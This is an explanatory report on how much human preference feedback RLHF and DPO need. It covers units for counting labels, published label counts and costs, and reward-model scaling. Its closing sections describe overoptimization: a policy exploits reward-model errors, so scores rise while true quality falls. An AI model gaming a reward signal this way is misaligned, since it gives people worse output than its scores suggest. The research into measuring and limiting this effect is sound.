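# How much human feedback alignment methods need, and how to compare them fairly

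## What is being counted when a model learns from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. After its initial training, a language model can continue almost any text, but this is very different from answering a question well or declining a dangerous request. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better, and RLHF relies on that ability. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the modern version on video games and simulated robots. People watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one with the better behaviour. The researchers aimed to produce behaviour that people prefer "while making as few queries as possible to the human".

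Collecting human judgements takes money and time, so it is useful for a method to need few queries. A project's annotation budget is the limit on how much feedback it can collect, measured in labels, hours or money. A method's feedback efficiency is how well it performs for a given budget. Researchers have proposed many ways to raise that efficiency, but whether one method beats another can depend on which unit they use to measure the budget.

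### One prompt through the pipeline

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF for language models into three phases. In the first, supervised finetuning (SFT), people write good responses to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate those responses. This produces the first version of the policy, the field's word for the model seen as a rule for producing responses.

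Suppose a tenant writes that the landlord is keeping the deposit because of a scuff on the wall, and asks what to do. The policy chooses each next piece of text partly at random, so two runs give two responses. Response A explains fair wear and tear and suggests asking for an itemised list of deductions. Response B is a long recommendation to see a lawyer. An annotator picks A. This choice is one preference label, a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. It doesn't mean that A is correct. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the model can still learn from a sound choice between responses even if all of them are wrong.

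Asking a person about every response that the policy produces during training would be far too expensive, so in the second phase developers fit a reward model, which predicts people's choices. They usually take the finetuned model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores with choices:

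P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, their exponentials are 4.48 and 1.65, and the predicted chance that the annotator picks A is 4.48/(4.48 + 1.65), or about 73%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win.

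Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For each label, it reduces

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is the Bradley-Terry formula rewritten in terms of the score difference. When the annotator picks A, as predicted, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator had picked B, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed the scores the other way almost three times as hard. The formula predicts hardly any mistakes when the gap is wide, but real annotators misclick and lose concentration even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random. With a score gap of 3, that assumption lowers the predicted agreement from 95% to about 91%.

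The third phase, reinforcement learning, needs no further labels. In this phase, the policy learns from human labels only through the reward model, which scores the policy's answers to prompts. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using prompts without human labels in this phase to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

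That makes the reward model's errors important. A policy that maximises the score alone may exploit them, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, until true quality stops rising or falls (overoptimization, in the field's vocabulary). Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score:

reward = r − β · log(p/p0)

Here p is the probability the current policy gives the response, p0 is the probability under the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If response A has become three times as probable as it was at the start, log(p/p0) is log 3, or about 1.1, so with β at 0.2 the penalty is 0.22 and the score falls from 1.5 to 1.28. The average of log(p/p0) over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives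 two reasons for this KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

### The same labels without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, goes from the labels to the policy in one stage. The derivation is short enough to follow in words. For any reward r, the policy that maximises reward minus KL penalty has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for r gives β·log(p/p0), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains can go straight into the reward-model loss in place of the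 scores:

loss = −log σ( β·log[p(chosen)/p0(chosen)] − β·log[p(rejected)/p0(rejected)] )

For each labelled pair, training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the most weight. Before training, p equals p0, so the implied chance of the annotator's choice is 50%. With β at 0.1, making the chosen response twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable raises that chance only to about 53%. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the starting model before it fits the labels. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so, as Lambert notes, both probabilities can fall as long as that of the rejected response falls further.

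DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or sample new responses during training, which saves computation and a good deal of engineering. Each label costs the same as before. Whether DPO needs fewer labels can't be derived from the algebra and has to be tested by experiment.

### Whose responses the annotator sees

In offline collection, people label a fixed set of responses once, typically before the policy starts to change. In online collection, they repeatedly label responses from the policy as it trains. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that online collection is needed because, once the policy has moved far from its starting point, a reward model trained on the old responses has to score text unlike anything in its training data.

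Papers use these terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, use "online" only for adjusting both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 choices. They use "periodic" for repeatedly collecting many batches from the latest policy and then retraining from the original starting point on all the data so far. Stiennon and colleagues also alternated between collecting large batches of labels, partly on responses from the current policy, and retraining, but they called this the offline setting. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, classifies DPO as offline because it learns from pairs collected in advance, although its loss can also be used with fresh pairs.

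A procedure can reasonably be called online if earlier labels helped shape the responses that annotators see later. By that test, Stiennon and colleagues' procedure was online, with long gaps between updates. A fair comparison of an "online" result from one paper with an "offline" result from another requires first checking each paper's schedule of labeling and model updates.

### From win rate to learning curve

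Performance usually means a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. A win rate of 50% is a tie. Both the opponent and the judge vary between papers. Ouyang and colleagues compared their models with their own largest SFT model, while Stiennon and colleagues compared theirs with human-written summaries. Asghari and colleagues used a simulated annotator, a model standing in for people, as the judge. They averaged its predicted probability of preferring the trained model's response across 1,000 prompts kept out of training. A model that wins 65% of comparisons against a weak opponent may be worse than one that wins 55% against a strong opponent, so win rates are comparable only if the opponent, judge and prompts match.

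A learning curve plots performance against the number of labels used. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review from ecology, describes learning curves as the dominant way to evaluate methods that choose which examples to label. With offline collection, each point on the curve normally requires a separate training run, one on the first 1,000 labels, another on the first 2,000, and so on. A single online run reaches each smaller budget before the largest, so its checkpoints supply the points. Asghari and colleagues argue for a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each doubling of the labels has the same width, because a linear axis obscures differences in how methods scale.

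### Prompts, comparisons, votes, minutes and money

The horizontal axis of that curve needs a unit, and there are at least five candidates.

A dataset has more comparisons than prompts when annotators see more than two responses to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank between four and nine responses per prompt. Ranking K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine, so a dataset of 1,000 prompts might hold 6,000 comparisons or 36,000. These comparisons are not independent, because an annotator who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and identifying one order takes about 18.5 bits of information, roughly half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons into one dataset as if they were separate, the reward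 model overfitted, so they switched to processing all the comparisons from a prompt together. Ziegler and colleagues instead asked people to pick the best of four responses, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more options. Each answer shows that one response beat three others but leaves the order of those three unknown.

When several people judge the same pair, there are more votes than comparisons. A thousand pairs with three votes each can be reported as 1,000 comparisons or 3,000 preference labels. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five annotators to measure agreement and included the repeats in their label counts, so every 100 distinct queries yield 120 labels. Their counts also include labels they collected to check progress.

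Some judgements are never counted. In Christiano and colleagues' study, annotators could mark two clips as impossible to compare, and the dataset excluded those pairs even though someone had spent time on them. Lambert warns buyers of preference data to expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Information can also be lost without changing the count. Many interfaces let an annotator record that A is much better than B, but developers commonly reduce this to "A is better" before training.

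Counting comparisons can greatly overstate how much more human time one method needs than another. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the closest earlier work but used less than ten times as much human time, because they showed people short clips, while the earlier studies asked people to judge whole sequences of behaviour.

Measuring feedback in money includes wages, which depend on the skill a task demands, and can also include computing. *Feature Alignment* (2024), a paper on choosing which examples to label, calculates the total cost as the number of labels times the price per label, plus the cost of training. Papers on RLHF often count more narrowly. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) measures efficiency in queries to the annotator. Its method generates 20 responses to every prompt and uses a group of reward models to label the prompts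 on which they mostly agree. The query count excludes the extra responses and the machine-made labels, though the paper reports computing costs separately. Counting queries is a reasonable choice for a project that is short of human labels but a poor guide for one that is short of computing power.

The choice of what to count can greatly affect a comparison, as an invented example shows. A housing charity wants an assistant for tenants and tries two methods, which reach the same win rate. In the first, "pairs", annotators compare two responses to each of 6,000 prompts, and the charity trains the policy once. In the second, "rankings", annotators rank five responses to each of 1,500 prompts, and the charity retrains the policy eight times along the way so that the responses stay current. Annotators take a minute to read a prompt, half a minute to read each response, and another minute to put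 five responses in order, so a pair takes 2 minutes and a ranking takes 4.5. They earn $20 an hour, and each round of training costs $400.

| Unit | Pairs | Rankings | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 6,000 | 1,500 | Rankings |
| Comparisons | 6,000 | 15,000 | Pairs |
| Annotator hours | 200 | 112.5 | Rankings |
| Wages | $4,000 | $2,250 | Rankings |
| Wages and computing | $4,400 | $5,450 | Pairs |

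The ranking of the two methods changes three times down the table. Each row accurately measures how much feedback the methods took, so a paper could make either method look better by reporting only one row.

### The label-savings ratio

*Estimating Optimal Active Learning via Model Retraining Improvement* (2015) describes two ways to compare two learning curves. One can fix the number of labels and compare performance, reading the graph vertically, or fix the performance and compare the number of labels needed to reach it, reading horizontally. The label-savings ratio uses the horizontal comparison, dividing the number of labels method A needs to reach a stated performance by the number method B needs.

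The idea predates its use in RLHF. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (2018) defines data efficiency in the same way, averaging the error over the randomness in the data and the algorithm so that a single lucky run doesn't count. *STREAMLINE* (2023) gives a simple example. If random selection needs 200 labels to reach some score and another method needs 100, the second method has an efficiency of 2×. *Feature Alignment* reports the share of labels saved, which is equivalent. A ratio of 2 is a saving of 50%, and a ratio of 10 is a saving of 90%.

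Here is a sketched pair of curves, with invented win rates against a common opponent:

| Labels used | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 58% |
| 2,000 | 55% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 58% | 61% |
| 8,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 16,000 | 64% | 62% |

To reach 58%, A needs 4,000 labels and B needs 1,000, a ratio of 4. To reach 61%, they need 8,000 and 4,000, a ratio of 2. At 64% there is no ratio, because B levels off before reaching it within this budget. A claim that B "needs four times fewer labels" should therefore state the target performance, since it is true in this table at 58% but would badly mislead anyone aiming for 64%.

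The ratio also depends on how quickly the slower method improves as labels are added. Method A gains three points each time the labels double, so it needs twice as many labels to close a three-point gap. If it gained only one point per doubling, it would need eight times as many. A modest difference in quality can therefore produce a very large ratio when the older method has nearly stopped improving.

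The ratio also depends on the unit of the axis. In the charity's project, where both methods end at the same win rate, pairs use 4 times as many prompts as rankings but only 0.4 times as many comparisons.

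## How much human feedback have real systems used?

Published label counts range from the 700 comparisons per task that Christiano and colleagues collected for simulated robots to the 26 million preference pairs used to train *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a family of reward models. Much of that range comes from differences in what developers counted and in who or what did the judging. The largest disclosed count of newly collected human comparisons is about 1.4 million, from 2023. The much larger totals since then consist mostly of labels that models made or checked.

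### Human labels up to 2023

The first projects taught narrow skills. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human choices to make a model continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and 60,000 to train it to summarise. Annotators recruited and managed by Scale AI made the choices, working from written instructions and about 100 examples the researchers had labelled. A year later Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries.

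InstructGPT had to follow many kinds of instructions. Ouyang and colleagues measured its reward-model dataset in prompts and reported about 33,000, labelled by around 40 contractors. Each prompt's ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons, so the dataset contains roughly 198,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons of chat responses for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). About 118,000 concern helpfulness, and the other 44,000 come from red teaming, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of two. The total leaves out every pair for which the annotator chose the weakest preference rating available. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so the total represents roughly 40,000 conversations. When the researchers vetted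 their annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, they found that about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data.

Meta's feedback dataset for Llama 2 was much larger. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that they collected 1,418,091 new human comparisons and added about 1.5 million from public datasets. Over a million of the public comparisons came from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where people were rating answers for other readers, not working as paid annotators.

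### Human and AI labels since 2024

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports using only about 20,000 human-annotated examples for the entire alignment process. Half were for supervised finetuning, and half were rated responses for the reward model and preference training. Models generated more than 98% of the finetuning and preference data. The Allen Institute for AI's *Tülu 3* (2024) went further in replacing human feedback, using GPT-4o to rate the responses in the roughly 270,000 preference pairs that trained the smallest model in the original release. For much of the preference data in *Olmo 3* (2025), the same institute did not have responses rated at all. It took the preferred response from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, assuming the large model's would usually be better.

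NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent account of buying human labels. The released dataset has 40,476 samples, each a pair of responses that three to five people judged independently. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. People with relevant degrees judged the science questions, and people with work experience in software judged the programming questions. Annotators also wrote a sentence or two to justify each judgement. The researchers dropped a sample if any annotator considered neither response valid. For the rest, they kept the three judgements that agreed most, and discarded the sample if those three still differed widely. The released pairs therefore required at least 121,000 judgements, and the discarded samples required an unstated number more. Some of the released pairs are ties, which the researchers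 did not use to train reward models.

Other developers then reused these labels. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) lists 82,000 preference pairs for its reward model, of which about 50,000 come from HelpSteer3 and an earlier dataset in the series. Some of the others were built by prompting a stronger model to write a bad response and a weaker model to write a good one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) combines HelpSteer3 with synthetic safety data and part of a collection of 140,000 votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the Nemotron 3 Nano dataset. Adding these reports' totals would count the same 40,000 pairs several times.

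Older labels are still in use too. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes what is in a widely used open mixture of almost 800,000 pairs. The largest human-labelled part is 115,396 helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data. People's judgements make up about a third of the mixture, counting the other human-labelled sets and votes from Reddit. GPT-4 labelled about 45%, and most of the rest is a set of reasoning problems.

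It's harder to separate human from AI labels in Skywork-Reward-V2. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million existing pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. In the first stage, which accumulated about a million pairs, people labelled some and language models labelled others, using the human-labelled pairs as examples. The second stage involved no people. Pairs kept their existing labels if the current reward model agreed with them, and language models judged the rest. Liu and colleagues also let their human annotators consult search engines and AI assistants, as long as a person made the final judgement, and they call the result human annotation. Wang and colleagues allowed search engines but prohibited language models, so the two projects' "human labels" may contain quite different amounts of human work.

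| Year | Source | Task | Human labels | Human judges | AI-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots, video games | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per game | Contractors | None |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Text style, summaries | 5,000 choices among four for style, 60,000 for summaries | Scale AI annotators | None |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 64,832 comparisons | Contractors | None |
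| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Following instructions | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | About 40 contractors | None |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Chat | About 162,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers | None |
| 2023 | Touvron and colleagues | Chat | 1,418,091 new comparisons | Hired annotators | None among the new comparisons |
| 2024 | *Nemotron-4 340B* | General assistant | About 10,000 rated examples | Hired annotators | Most of the preference data |
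| 2024 | *Tülu 3* (smallest model) | General assistant | None | None | About 270,000 pairs |
| 2025 | Wang and colleagues | Chat, science, code, 13 languages | 40,476 pairs, three to five judgements each | Over 6,400 annotators | None |
| 2025 | Liu and colleagues | Reward models | Part of about 1 million pairs | Annotators with AI tools | Most of 26 million pairs, made or checked by models |
| 2025 | *Nemotron-Cascade* | Reward model | About 50,000 pairs, all reused | Annotators of the HelpSteer datasets | Some of the other 32,000 pairs |

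### What developers disclose now

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both published counts of the human feedback they had used. The following year, OpenAI left details of how it had built its datasets out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, Lambert also knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

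Commercial secrecy explains much of this. *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025), a report for *Time*, describes what each company asks its experts to do as a closely guarded secret. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a data supplier, OpenAI and Google reportedly began winding down their work with it. Garrett Lord, chief executive of Scale's competitor Handshake, told *Time* that laboratories don't want their rivals to find out what data they use.

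Even the more open reports of 2026 give less detail about the amount of human feedback used than the papers of 2022 did. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mentions "newly collected preference data" for RLHF but gives no number. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports a preference dataset of 2,243 prompts, most with one accepted response and two or three rejected ones. But the DPO stage used 195,123 examples, so this dataset can have supplied only a small part of them.

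Preference labels also cover less of the training than they once did. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the main reinforcement learning stage relies on rewards that can be checked, and in software-engineering training, the model's code is scored by running hidden tests. For chat, one model writes several responses and a reward model picks the best one for the model being trained to imitate. Even a complete count of preference labels for such a system would miss the human work of designing the tasks and checks.

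### What a label costs

In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that a human preference label costs $0.67. They used the list price of Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words for classification, and an average length of 304 words for a document with two candidate summaries. In another chapter of his textbook, Lambert puts the cost of a human preference at around a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars.

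Longer texts account for much of that spread. An average HelpSteer3 sample contains 2,638 characters of conversation and two responses of 1,695 characters each, the equivalent of about 1,000 English words. At the rate Lee and colleagues assumed, one judgement would cost about $2.20, and three to five judgements would cost between $6.60 and $11. The released dataset would have cost roughly $270,000 to $450,000, before any extra pay for programmers and scientists. This rough estimate is of the same order as the $500,000 Lambert gives for one of the smaller contracts.

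Pay varies even more than length. Many of Scale's contract workers earn just dollars a day through a subsidiary, Perrigo (2025) reported in *Meta's $15 Billion Scale AI Deal Could Leave Gig Workers Behind*. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). If an attorney takes ten minutes over a comparison at that rate, the label costs $67, a hundred times Lee and colleagues' estimate.

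Some suppliers sell records of people using software, which are not preference labels. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry by 硅星人Pro, lists quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour. A complete record of someone doing a work task can sell for around 10,000 yuan.

The best-known figure for total spending comes from Lord, who told Perrigo in 2025 that each leading AI company spent around $1 billion a year on human data. Lord sells such data, so he is well placed to know but also has an interest in making the market look large. At $0.67 per label, $1 billion would buy about 1.5 billion preference labels, a thousand times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2, so the companies are almost certainly spending most of the money on something else. Perrigo reports that the most lucrative data now comes from people with PhDs who write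 down each step they take in solving a problem.

Financial figures for one supplier make spending on that scale plausible. Mercor, which hires professionals to train and evaluate models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. About two-thirds of revenue, or some $410 million over the six months, goes to contractors. Mercor's website, in *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, puts the figure at over $4 million a day. These sums can't be converted into a number of labels because they cover written solutions, evaluations and other work as well as comparisons.

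### Labels used and labels needed

A disclosed count shows how many labels a developer bought and kept. The number needed is the smallest that would have reached the same performance, and finding it requires retraining with fewer labels. Developers rarely do this for a finished system because it means paying for training runs that they expect to produce worse results. Some plot reward model accuracy against the amount of data, as Bai and colleagues did, but this does not directly measure the quality of the policy trained on the reward model.

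Ziegler and colleagues trained their style policies on 5,000 labels and again on 20,000, then had people compare the results. People preferred the 5,000-label policy 48% of the time for cheerfulness and 47% for descriptiveness, which is close to a tie. If the researchers had trained only on 20,000 labels, a reader who took that number as the requirement would have overestimated it about fourfold. The researchers gave no error bars because they couldn't estimate how much results vary between training runs, so a small benefit from the extra labels remains possible.

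The amount of feedback needed depends on the target performance, as the label-savings ratio does. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of an early version of their dataset that contained 16 million. It outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Scores kept rising as they added more curated data.

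Developers can buy more feedback than they need because a contract determines the number of labels, whether or not performance has stopped improving. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the first weeks spent on calibration. A team that has seen no improvement by the end may still have to keep collecting data, using responses from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model.

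A label count can also understate what is needed to get the desired behaviour. The 60,000 labels for summarisation produced a model that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Annotators liked the summaries, possibly because copying is a quick sign of accuracy, and more labels of the same kind would probably have reinforced the copying. Getting summaries in the model's own words would have required different instructions for the annotators.

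A small count can also leave out the human feedback used to train earlier models that a system relied on. NVIDIA's 20,000 human-annotated examples were enough for Nemotron-4 partly because the company could generate the rest with models that had already been through alignment training, including Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* likewise started from Qwen3, a finished model from Alibaba. A developer without access to such models would probably need more than 20,000 examples, though nobody has published an experiment showing how many more.

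硅星人Pro reports that model developers now calculate the return on the data they buy, blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be very poor, and run ablations, which compare training with and without a particular batch. Such tests come much closer than purchase totals to measuring how much data is needed.

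## How much does performance improve with more labels?

An ablation shows how much one batch of labels improved performance, and a learning curve gives some idea of how much doubling the number of labels would help. Returns diminish in the published curves, but at different rates. Most of these curves measure the performance of the reward model, not the policy that people end up using.

### Reward-model accuracy

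A reward model gets a comparison right if it gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose. Guessing would be right half the time. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic measured how accuracy on unseen comparisons rises with the number of labels.

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, ran a similar test for a model that answers questions by searching the web, with up to about 16,000 comparisons. Bai and colleagues went a step further and fitted a formula to their helpfulness data:

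accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm next to the formula, but elsewhere it gives log(64) as about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. Doubling D therefore adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about one percentage point. In base 10 it would add less than half a point.

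| Source | Task | Gain from doubling the labels | Gain from doubling the reward model's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Nakano and colleagues | Answers with web sources | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Bai and colleagues | Helpful chat | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |

Each extra point of accuracy requires doubling the dataset, which takes many more labels once the dataset is large. By Bai and colleagues' formula, a reward model with 100 billion parameters reaches 72% accuracy with 80,000 comparisons. Reaching 77% would take about 2.2 million, or 28 times as many, which is far outside the range they measured.

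The formula held only for the helpfulness comparisons. When Bai and colleagues trained on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, the curves looked quite different, with a sharp change somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suspected this had to do with the size of the model that wrote the summaries. Oddly, another team found a steady 1.1 points per doubling in this dataset, while Bai and colleagues found no simple trend, possibly because they took their curves from a single pass through the data at a fixed learning rate, without a separate training run for each budget.

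Reward models also seem to need a minimum number of labels before they improve much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. After 2,000 comparisons the loss was 0.686, and after 8,000 it was 0.655. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave 0.684, so the improvement at 8,000 came from new labels, not longer training. The threshold of 2,000 can't be universal, since Christiano and colleagues taught simulated robots with 700 comparisons. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models don't pass the threshold much earlier, but they note that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

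Accuracy eventually has to level off as labels are added, because human choices are partly unpredictable. In Bai and colleagues' project, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the data, was already approaching the accuracy of a single person. The gains per doubling in the table do not account for this ceiling.

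More recent work on reward models often measures how they improve with size and computing power rather than with more labels. For example, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) fits a smooth law relating error to computing power, which doesn't help someone decide how many labels to buy.

### From a better reward model to a better policy

An extra point of reward-model accuracy doesn't correspond to any fixed improvement in the policy. Nakano and colleagues tested two ways of using their comparisons. With best-of-n sampling, the model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one. People preferred the chosen answers to the starting model's 68% of the time. When the team instead trained the policy with reinforcement learning, people preferred its answers to the starting model's only 58% of the time. Both methods used the same number of labels, so a curve of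 reward-model accuracy would show no difference between them.

Accuracy is also an average over the pairs in the test set. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy drops when both responses in a pair score highly. This is a problem for training, because a policy produces more of these pairs as it improves.

Gao and colleagues, however, found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons hold up equally well when a policy is optimized against them, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data. If this is right, the reward model's error is useful for judging the policy, but only when considered together with how hard the policy is being optimized.

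"More data" in this literature can mean labels for the reward model or prompts for the policy, and the two have quite different effects. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested both in *Does RLHF Scale?*. For the reward model, they took 11,000 maths questions and varied how many they used and how many solutions each one had. More of either helped the reward model pick correct solutions. For a training set of a given size, more questions worked better than more solutions per question, and the gain from adding questions was close to linear over the range they tried.

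For the policy, they collected more than 200,000 prompts and tracked performance as training went through them. The score from the reward model kept rising, but results on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly at first and then barely moved. The extra prompts had no preference labels, so this isn't evidence that more preference labels hardly help the policy. The reward model stayed the same throughout, and after a while the policy had little more to learn from it. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that performance fell as the share of newly collected prompts used in training rose from 10% to 20% and then 50%. The paper's explanation is that good prompts are scarce.

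Hou and colleagues also found that larger policies gained less. With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a policy of 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one of 200 billion. A label-savings ratio measured on a small policy may therefore not hold for a large one. A large policy might even reach the target performance before any feedback.

### Overoptimization

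Overoptimization is mild when the score rises but results stay flat, and severe when true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

Tracing the whole curve with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth, though it may not be a fair substitute. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs, optimized a policy against each proxy, and measured how the gold score changed.

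They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. If, to use made-up numbers, α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak rises to 1.25 and moves to d = 2.5. Better labels can therefore raise the best achievable quality and make it safe to optimize further before stopping.

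Gao and colleagues found that more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. But α and β changed much less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model, and the researchers offered no formula for the effect of adding labels.

Gao and colleagues attribute the drop in quality mostly to the policy producing responses unlike the ones the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They give this explanation because noise alone doesn't account for the drop. The response with the highest score owes that score partly to quality and partly to noise. If the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any rise in the score is a real improvement, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never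 drops.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten responses, a passage about a tornado from a hundred, and one about a pothole from 30,000. The gold model scored the tornado passage far lower than the sponge, and the pothole passage slightly higher. Results on single questions are erratic like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

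Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same effect with human judges two years earlier, so it isn't an artefact of using a gold model. They trained policies with different strengths of KL penalty and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences.

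Developers use the KL penalty partly to prevent this. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked no better than stopping training early, since the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Dropping the reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits their results. Its typical error was half that of a simpler quadratic curve.

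The effect of policy size is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes and found that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, against a judge that reasons in writing before giving a verdict. The largest policy had the highest peak but reached it first, at around step 130 of training, compared with around step 320 for the policy half its size. The two smallest were still near their best when the recorded training ended. These results don't strictly conflict, because one study measured KL divergence and the other counted steps, but they do mean that a stopping point found on a small policy may be too late for a large one.

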